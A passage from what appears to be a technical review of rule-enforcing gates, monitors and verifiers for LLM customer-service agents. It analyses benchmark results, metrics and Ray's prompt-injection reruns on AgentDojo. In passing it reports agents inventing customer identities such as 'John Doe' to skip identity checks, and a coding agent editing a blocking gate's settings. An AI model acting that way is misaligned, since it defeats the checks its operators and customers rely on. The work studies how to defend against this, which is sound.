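The check and the write also have to be one step. When they were separate and another process changed the record between them, the check prevented no unsafe writes. With random timing, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so the risk is small if the check comes immediately before the write. An airline can remove the risk with a single database command that cancels P4L8 only if the conditions still hold. Locking the record does the same and gave 89.8% safe completions, because the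 other process had to wait. But the airline shouldn't hold a lock while a customer decides, since nobody else could update the booking.

The guard also shouldn't take the record's version number from the model. When it did, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard used the number the program had stored.

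### Soteria's recovery path

A blocked agent may know why the gate refused and still not know how to continue. Soteria, whose formulas people check clause by clause, gives the agent a verified plan:

1. A model writes a plan from ready-made procedures, such as "cancel" and "refund". The plan sets out the calls, their order and the conditions for each branch.
2. A verifier checks that each call's arguments are valid, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model revises the plan, within a limit of eight retries.
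3. The agent receives the plan as a flowchart, which shrinks as results arrive. It may still choose other calls.
4. A monitor checks each call before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent looks in the flowchart for another way forward.

If the assistant tried to cancel K7R2 right after looking it up, the monitor would block the call and the flowchart would show that the eligibility checks come next. Once those checks failed, the only remaining branch would be to tell the customer that the airline can't cancel the booking. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best one it has and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

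He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guards. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, with the best of those four alternatives before the arrow and Soteria after it:

| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Toolathlon, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
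| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains are large, but they don't show how much the recovery path contributed, because He et al. tested plans without the monitor but didn't test the reverse. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Opus 4.6 finished more Toolathlon tasks without Soteria (30.2%) than with it, if tasks completed with violations are counted. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 to 12.5 cents, because it writes a new plan after every customer message.

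### Asking a person

A person can decide cases that no rule settles, such as whether an illness counts as a covered reason. People are much less useful for approving routine actions. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, described earlier, users approved nearly every request, and paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they handled more requests.

Suppose an airline employee receives 100 requests a day, two of which break a rule. At the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6%, the employee would stop one violation about every four days, and at their later rate of 5%, one every ten days. A real employee would probably do better, but the airline shouldn't rely on that. Code should block clear violations, so that the employee receives only the few cases that need judgement, with the facts needed to decide them.

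An approval should cover one action and expire if nobody uses it. In NOMOS, every attempted write uses up the user's confirmation, so a retry after a failure needs a new one. Yu and colleagues require this because an agent that retries on its own can drift far from the call the user approved. The application should also recheck the approval as it acts. When Zheng and colleagues' program checked authorisation in one system and then wrote to another, 9.1% of all decisions led to unsafe writes, because somebody had withdrawn the authorisation in between. If no employee answers a request for approval, the request should lapse, since otherwise a customer could get a forbidden refund by asking at night.

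### Keeping the gate and its log out of the agent's reach

All these responses depend on the agent being unable to change them. An agent that can edit the refund cap can approve any refund, and one that can write to the log can remove the evidence. An agent can do this without bad intentions. If a coding agent is told to get a script working and the gate blocks the script, the agent may treat editing the gate's settings as an ordinary repair.

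In Agentao, Jin and colleagues therefore separate the agent, which proposes actions, from the host application, which authorises and records them. The airline can do this by running the gate under a separate account and giving only that account the booking system password. The agent should have no tool that changes rules, approvals or log entries, and no way to restart or switch off the gate. Employees who change the rules should use a separate login that the agent never handles.

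### A response for each airline rule

| Rule | If the agent breaks it | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Refuse with the reason and offer an employee's help | Refuse, then hand over to an employee |
| Identity | Refuse and ask the customer to verify; stop after three wrong codes | Refuse |
| Refund cap | Refuse and state what remains; an employee decides on the rest | Hold the payment as pending |
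| Private data | Refuse if code finds known data; ask an employee if only the judge objects | Hold the email |
| Form | Return the error for correction, up to three times | Log the failure and pass the request to an employee |

The airline should refuse a doubtful cancellation because the seat may be gone before anyone notices a mistake. A short delay usually does less harm, but a customer whose 24-hour window is about to close could lose the right to cancel. The application should therefore record the time of the request, and the employee should use that time to judge eligibility.

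Under the identity rule, a refusal delays an honest customer by only a minute, while accepting the wrong person could make someone else lose their flight. Three wrong codes are a reason to stop, because a stranger could otherwise keep guessing. The refund cap allows a gentler response, since the airline can hold a payment and release it later with little harm to anyone.

Emailing private data is the hardest violation to reverse, so the airline should hold an email even when the privacy check has only timed out. The refusal shouldn't repeat the private data, because the agent might copy it into its next message. The form rule is the only rule whose check can fail without stopping the request. This is because an employee can still read a badly formatted request, and the refund cap still applies before any money leaves the airline.

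## What rules cost and gain in completed tasks

A gate that refuses to cancel K7R2 prevents a violation, but it can't make the assistant do anything useful afterwards. The airline also needs to know how many customers still get what they came for, and the same gate can appear to help or hurt depending on how they are counted.

### Safe and unsafe success

Suppose the airline tests its assistant in n conversations, each with one task. For conversation i, let yᵢ be 1 if the assistant completed the task correctly and 0 if it didn't. Let vᵢ be 1 if the assistant broke a rule on the way and 0 if it didn't. Then

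task success = Σ yᵢ / n

safe success = Σ yᵢ(1 − vᵢ) / n

unsafe success = task success − safe success.

Benchmarks such as *τ²-Bench* judge correctness mostly by whether the final database matches a reference. Cancelling K7R2 counts as a failure because the resulting database doesn't match. In an unsafe success, the final database is right but the agent broke a rule to get there, such as by skipping the identity check.

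Here are 100 invented conversations, before and after the airline installs a gate:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 50 | 55 |
| Unsafe success | 20 | 2 |
| Failure | 30 | 43 |
| Task success (safe and unsafe) | 70 | 57 |

The gate missed two of the 20 unsafe successes and stopped the other 18. The assistant then verified the customer and finished the task properly in eight of those, and gave up in the other ten. The gate also wrongly blocked three conversations that used to succeed safely. Task success fell by 13 points while safe success rose by 5.

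Let S and U be the safe and unsafe success before the gate. Let r be the share of unsafe successes that become safe ones, and f the share of safe successes lost to false blocks. Then

safe success afterwards = S + rU − fS = 50 + 0.4 × 20 − 0.06 × 50 = 55.

If the agent never recovers from a refusal, r is 0 and the gate can only lower this figure. The airline might still want the gate, because 18 fewer violations could be worth three lost tasks. The formula also leaves out failures that a gate turns into successes. For example, when a gate stops the cancellation of K7R2 and the assistant declines the request, a run that would have failed succeeds.

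### Success on every attempt

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent the assistant is. An assistant that averages 60% may solve the same 60 of 100 tasks every time and never solve the rest. It may also solve each task 60% of the time, in which case its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

The measure pass^k is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeded c times in m attempts, the estimate for that task is

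C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task with three successes in five attempts has an estimated pass^2 of 3/10. The airline can calculate the same figure for safe success by counting only attempts that broke no rule.

### A predictable verdict in an unpredictable application

The gate always blocks the cancellation of K7R2, but the assistant's next step may differ between runs. The assistant may explain the policy, hand the case to an employee or propose the same cancellation again.

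In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, gates helped agents complete one task but not another. In the first, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Two older OpenAI models solved this task in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. In the second, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent's call, but the agent never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

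| Airline tasks solved by GPT-4o mini | On an average attempt | On all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 26.0% |

If the whole application were predictable, each task would always succeed or always fail, and the two columns would be equal. The gates raised the ratio between them from 0.27 to 0.62, so the application became more consistent but not predictable. Yu and colleagues report a smaller increase with their NOMOS gate, from 0.51 to 0.67.

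### *The Verifier Tax*

The best-known evidence that enforcement may not help comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from the original *τ-bench*. Each model worked in three set-ups:

- The model calls tools directly, with nothing to check it.
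- The model plans a step, proposes an action and then, in a third role, verifies the proposal against general principles.
- The set-up is the same, but the verifier's instructions also contain the policy's rules.

The verifier was therefore a judge, and it was always the same model as the agent. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in one turn, the program ran the last proposal anyway. With three runs per task, there were 2 × 3 × 165 × 3 = 2,970 runs.

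A script then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changes before the customer's identity was verified, irreversible transactions without the customer's confirmation, and invented data. The table gives task success first and safe success second:

| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
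| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 cells. It was also close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low rates. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, safe success rose from 1 run in 150 to 8 and 7.

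The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low figures to agents that invent customer identifiers after the verifier blocks the legitimate route. The example in *The Verifier Tax* doesn't fit this explanation, because the agent had no verifier and nothing had blocked it. A customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the tool accepted this. The run counted as a success although the agent had never identified the customer.

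A verifier would probably have allowed the search too, because its instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identifier. An agent needs such tools to identify anyone. Yet all the violations that the script found in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs came from invented data, and 93.7% of those runs contained at least one.

Sah and colleagues instead propose a fixed check that would reject any identifier that no earlier tool call had retrieved. An airline's version would also have to accept details the customer typed, since customers usually supply their own booking numbers and the assistant could not otherwise make its first lookup.

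### What the 94% measures

The abstract of *The Verifier Tax* states that the verifier can intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions. The introduction and conclusion give this number as a share of episodes, but the results section defines it as the probability that the verifier intercepts a non-compliant proposal before it runs, which was 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Because the figure is a share of proposals, three rejections in one turn count as three interceptions, even if the program then runs the forbidden call.

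Even as a share of proposals, the 94.1% can hardly cover every violation that the script found, and it probably covers only those that the verifier checked for. GPT-OSS-20B had 1,035 retail runs, 690 of them with a verifier. If 93.7% of all the runs contained a violation, at least 625 of those 690 did. If each of the 625 contained a forbidden call that got through, and only 5.9% of forbidden proposals got through, the verifier must have rejected about 10,000 others. But it produced only 2,414 series of rejections in the entire study, and over 95% of those were a single rejection.

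### Recovery and cost in *The Verifier Tax*

Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that still ended in success. They report rates from 21% down to nearly zero and conclude that agents can't find a permitted alternative. But these agents also failed most of the time when nothing went wrong:

| What happened during the run | Task success |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
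| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection by itself was associated with a drop of less than three points, and harder tasks may explain part of that. GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases. The conclusion that more retries wouldn't help has better support, since only 28 runs reached the limit of three rejections and one of those succeeded.

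The two set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct one and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Both also added a planner, which accounts for part of the increase, so the study doesn't isolate how much verification added.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the finding its lowest grade for certainty, and its search found no independent replication. The study behind the finding shows that an unreliable model is poor at verifying its own work, but not that enforcement in general prevents agents from finishing tasks safely.

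### Code gates that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues got a more encouraging result with gates written in code. On the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. When they repeated the test with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, nearly the same gain.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. One would expect this pattern if the gates caused the improvement.

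To check the gates individually, Reddy and colleagues compared every refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal was correct if the reference solution also avoided that call:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
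| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The main test didn't include a fifth candidate, the basic economy gate, but it did include the baggage gate, even though 40 of that gate's 42 refusals blocked something the reference solution required. Every gate needs its own audit because the overall success rate can rise even when nearly all of one gate's refusals are wrong.

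Reddy and colleagues credit the eligibility gate with almost all of the gain, because it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, compared with the 12.4 points that the suite had added. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though all its refusals were correct. Effects of this size may be mostly noise, so the test supports their claim only weakly.

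With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates fired on 18 of the 50 tasks, so this model still attempted forbidden changes. However, the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, nobody repeated the test, and three tasks went worse when gates fired.

Reddy and colleagues also wrote their gates from the same policy that the test tasks exercise, and the repetition used new seeds but the same tasks. The gain depends on the choice of tasks, since it was 30 points on a subset of eight that they had picked for this kind of failure.

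### Why the two results differ

The 42% and "under 5%" figures are not directly comparable, because 42% is the rate of task success and "under 5%" is the rate of safe success. Reddy and colleagues scored only the final database, and none of their gates requires the agent to verify a customer or obtain a confirmation. If they had applied the script from *The Verifier Tax*, their safe success rate might have been far below 42%.

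Task success allows a fairer comparison. The code gates raised it by 12 points, while the model verifiers changed it by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. The kind of violation explains much of the difference. A forbidden cancellation corrupts the database, so stopping it can turn a failure into a success. When a false identity still leads to the right database, the task already counts as a success, so stopping the violation can only lower task success or leave it unchanged.

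The checks also used different information. The eligibility gate relied on the booking database. The verifier was a small model with the same weaknesses as the agent, and its instructions exempted from checking the searches that an agent could use to impersonate a customer.

The tools also affected the results. About 70% of the runs in *The Verifier Tax* were retail tasks, whose tools already refuse many forbidden calls. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, but they traced most of it to a programming error that blocked corrected retries.

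How easily an agent can recover from a refusal may matter more than how strong the agent is. After a refused cancellation, the agent often only has to decline the request or transfer the customer, but after a refused change for an unidentified customer, it has to obtain the missing details, check them and start again. The agents' strength seems to explain less because, without any checks, the two small open models solved 22.7% and 28.7% of their airline tasks, not much less than GPT-4o mini's 29.6%, although the versions of the benchmark differ.

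### Tests with newer models

The literature search for *Toward Safe LLM Agents* ended in May 2026, with a less systematic update in August. Later tests with newer models don't repeat the experiments in *The Verifier Tax*, but several provide evidence about when a gate helps.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate compiled from a benchmark's written policy. The gate stopped every violation that a program could detect from the database, and it blocked no action that the reference solutions required. Strict success rose only where agents often attempted such violations.

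Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, completed 71% of tasks on an average attempt and made wrongful changes in 23% of its runs, yet the rules would have fired in only 3 of 100 recorded runs. The researchers had decided beforehand to test the gate only if at least 15% of runs contained something it could catch, so they skipped the test. Most of this model's errors were evidently ones the rules would not catch, such as a wrong argument in a permitted call. An airline can make the same inexpensive check before it builds a gate.

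He and colleagues repeated their airline test of Soteria five times, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight to save money. Safe success averaged 50.8%, with a confidence interval that lay above the unguarded agent's but overlapped AgentSpec's. The repeated runs therefore don't establish that verified plans do better than AgentSpec's simpler rules.

The effect of Yu and colleagues' gate on task success depended on the kind of task. The gate raised success on airline tasks, and success did not fall on tasks where it never fired. Success fell slightly on retail tasks. The retail policy allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer change the address. Agents ran into this limit with and without the gate. On AgentDojo, where a legitimate payment can have the same form as an attacker's, the gate lowered success on ordinary tasks by up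 to 76 points.

These tests suggest that a code gate raises task success when agents often attempt violations that would spoil the result and those violations can be clearly identified from the data. The gate can greatly reduce task success when permitted and forbidden calls look alike.

### Ray's live reruns

Ray measured what a judge costs when its refusals affect a running agent. A 7-billion-parameter model worked through AgentDojo's four groups of tasks while planted instructions tried to misdirect it. In one condition, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored each tool call and the gate dropped those at or above the threshold. The table shows numbers of runs, without the gate and then with it. Ray reports shares for completed tasks, converted here to counts:

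| Tasks (runs per condition) | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (144) | 12 → 0 | 55 → 54 | 91% |
| Slack (105) | 25 → 3 | 23 → 17 | 60% |
| Travel (140) | 8 → 1 | 15 → 9 | 62% |
| Office work (560) | 0 → 0 | 148 → 91 | 85% |
| All (949) | 45 → 4 | 241 → 171 | 78% |

The gate reduced attack success from 4.7% to 0.4%, or by 41 attacks, and task success from 25.4% to 18.0%, or by 70 tasks. Of the 70 lost tasks, 57 were office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate. A company with these results could use the judge for payments and messages and leave it off elsewhere, though a stronger attack might succeed in the office tasks too.

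The share of calls blocked is a poor guide to how many fewer tasks the agent completes. In banking, the gate blocked 91% of calls, but the agent completed only one fewer task.

A less strict gate, with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold, blocked 12% of calls. Attacks fell from 45 to 30, which could be chance across the groups, and completed tasks fell only from 241 to 231. Gemma-2-9B did worse than expected from its scores on isolated instructions. At its strictest tested setting, it blocked 35% of banking calls, but attacks fell only from 12 to 9 and task success fell from 41% to 33%.

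Ray also reran 389 cases and compared each one with and without the stricter gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 cases and only with it in five. Ray takes these five as proof that a refusal can lead the agent to a different attack. That can happen, but outcomes also vary between identical runs. With the gentler gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, and some of those differences are probably ordinary variation. Running the ungated agent twice on every case would measure that variation.

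### Why recorded runs cannot predict the effect of a gate

It would be cheaper to take last month's recordings, have the judge score every call and count the violations that a gate would have stopped. A small example from Ray shows why this can go wrong:

- The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of those break a rule.
- It gives the other 60% a low score, and 20% of those break a rule.
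- If the gate blocks a proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always gets a low score. After a blocked high score, 60% of second proposals break a rule.

Without a gate, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of runs contain a violation. If the airline deletes all the calls with high scores from its recordings, only the violations with low scores remain:

predicted violations = 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

In live use, the gate blocks the same calls, but the agent tries again:

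actual violations = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%

The recordings contain no second proposals because nothing blocked the first. An agent that gives up after a refusal would produce the same recordings, and for that agent 12% would be correct. Ray proves that no analysis of ungated recordings and judge scores can always distinguish agents that give up after a refusal from agents that propose something else.

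A gate can do better if it records its own refusals, because it can then treat a low score as less reliable when it follows a blocked high one. In this example, with violations kept to 5% of runs, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

What agents do after a refusal varies widely. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard called AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to complete the authorised action. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised calls, and the agent did not recover and complete the task in any of those runs. These are small numbers from a single test.

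Some agents keep trying after being refused. In *Permission Denied* (2026), 675 of 2,051 coding-agent runs under a strict security policy met at least one refusal. Runs that were blocked from network access averaged 10.5 such refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a system privilege. Because one persistent agent can produce many blocked calls, an evaluation should count affected runs as well as blocked calls. On tasks that the policy affected, failed runs had 2.7 times as many refusals as successful ones, but this doesn't show that the refusals caused the failures.

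Recordings are still useful for finding faulty rules, as the earlier replays showed. To learn how a gate affects task completion, the airline has to run the assistant on the same tasks with and without the gate, preferably in a simulation where no real booking is at risk.

### The figures a fair evaluation should report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on guards. It covers the rule language, the data that the check trusts, the error rates at the threshold in use, and whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it. It also asks for live comparisons, and for the assumptions and examples behind any statistical guarantee. Together with the problems in the studies above, this suggests the following list:

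- Task success, safe success and unsafe success, with and without the gate, on the same tasks.
- Violations in failed runs, which none of those three figures includes.
- Success on all of k attempts.
- Refusals and false blocks for each gate separately, and the misses that a wider audit finds.
- What the agent was told after a refusal, and how often it then finished the task, with correct and false refusals kept apart.
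- Results on tasks that the authors of the rules had not seen.
- Time and money for each safe success.

All these figures need the same denominator. Sankar and colleagues count a run that ends without a score as a failure, and *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that organise knowledge, includes every run started. Leaving out crashed or unfinished runs would overstate the completion rate under a gate that makes agents loop until they reach a limit.

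*AutoOntologyBench* also provides a useful measure of cost:

cost per safe success = total cost of all runs / number of safe successes.

A verifier can increase the tokens used per run but reduce the tokens used per safe success. In *The Verifier Tax*, GLM-4-9B used an average of 58,300 tokens per airline run without a verifier and 130,200 with the general one. But it had one safe success in 150 runs without the verifier and eight with it, so the tokens used per safe success fell from about 8.7 million to 2.4 million. These figures are very rough because there were so few successes.

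A report should also state who or what judged a run to be safe. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that, in tests on *τ²-Bench*, agents without gates made premature commitments in 60 of 540 runs. People confirmed 11 such cases, and model judges of the GPT-4.1 class accepted 9 to 11 of them. An airline that relied on one of these judges would count most such violations as safe successes, so a gate that prevented them would appear to have no benefit.
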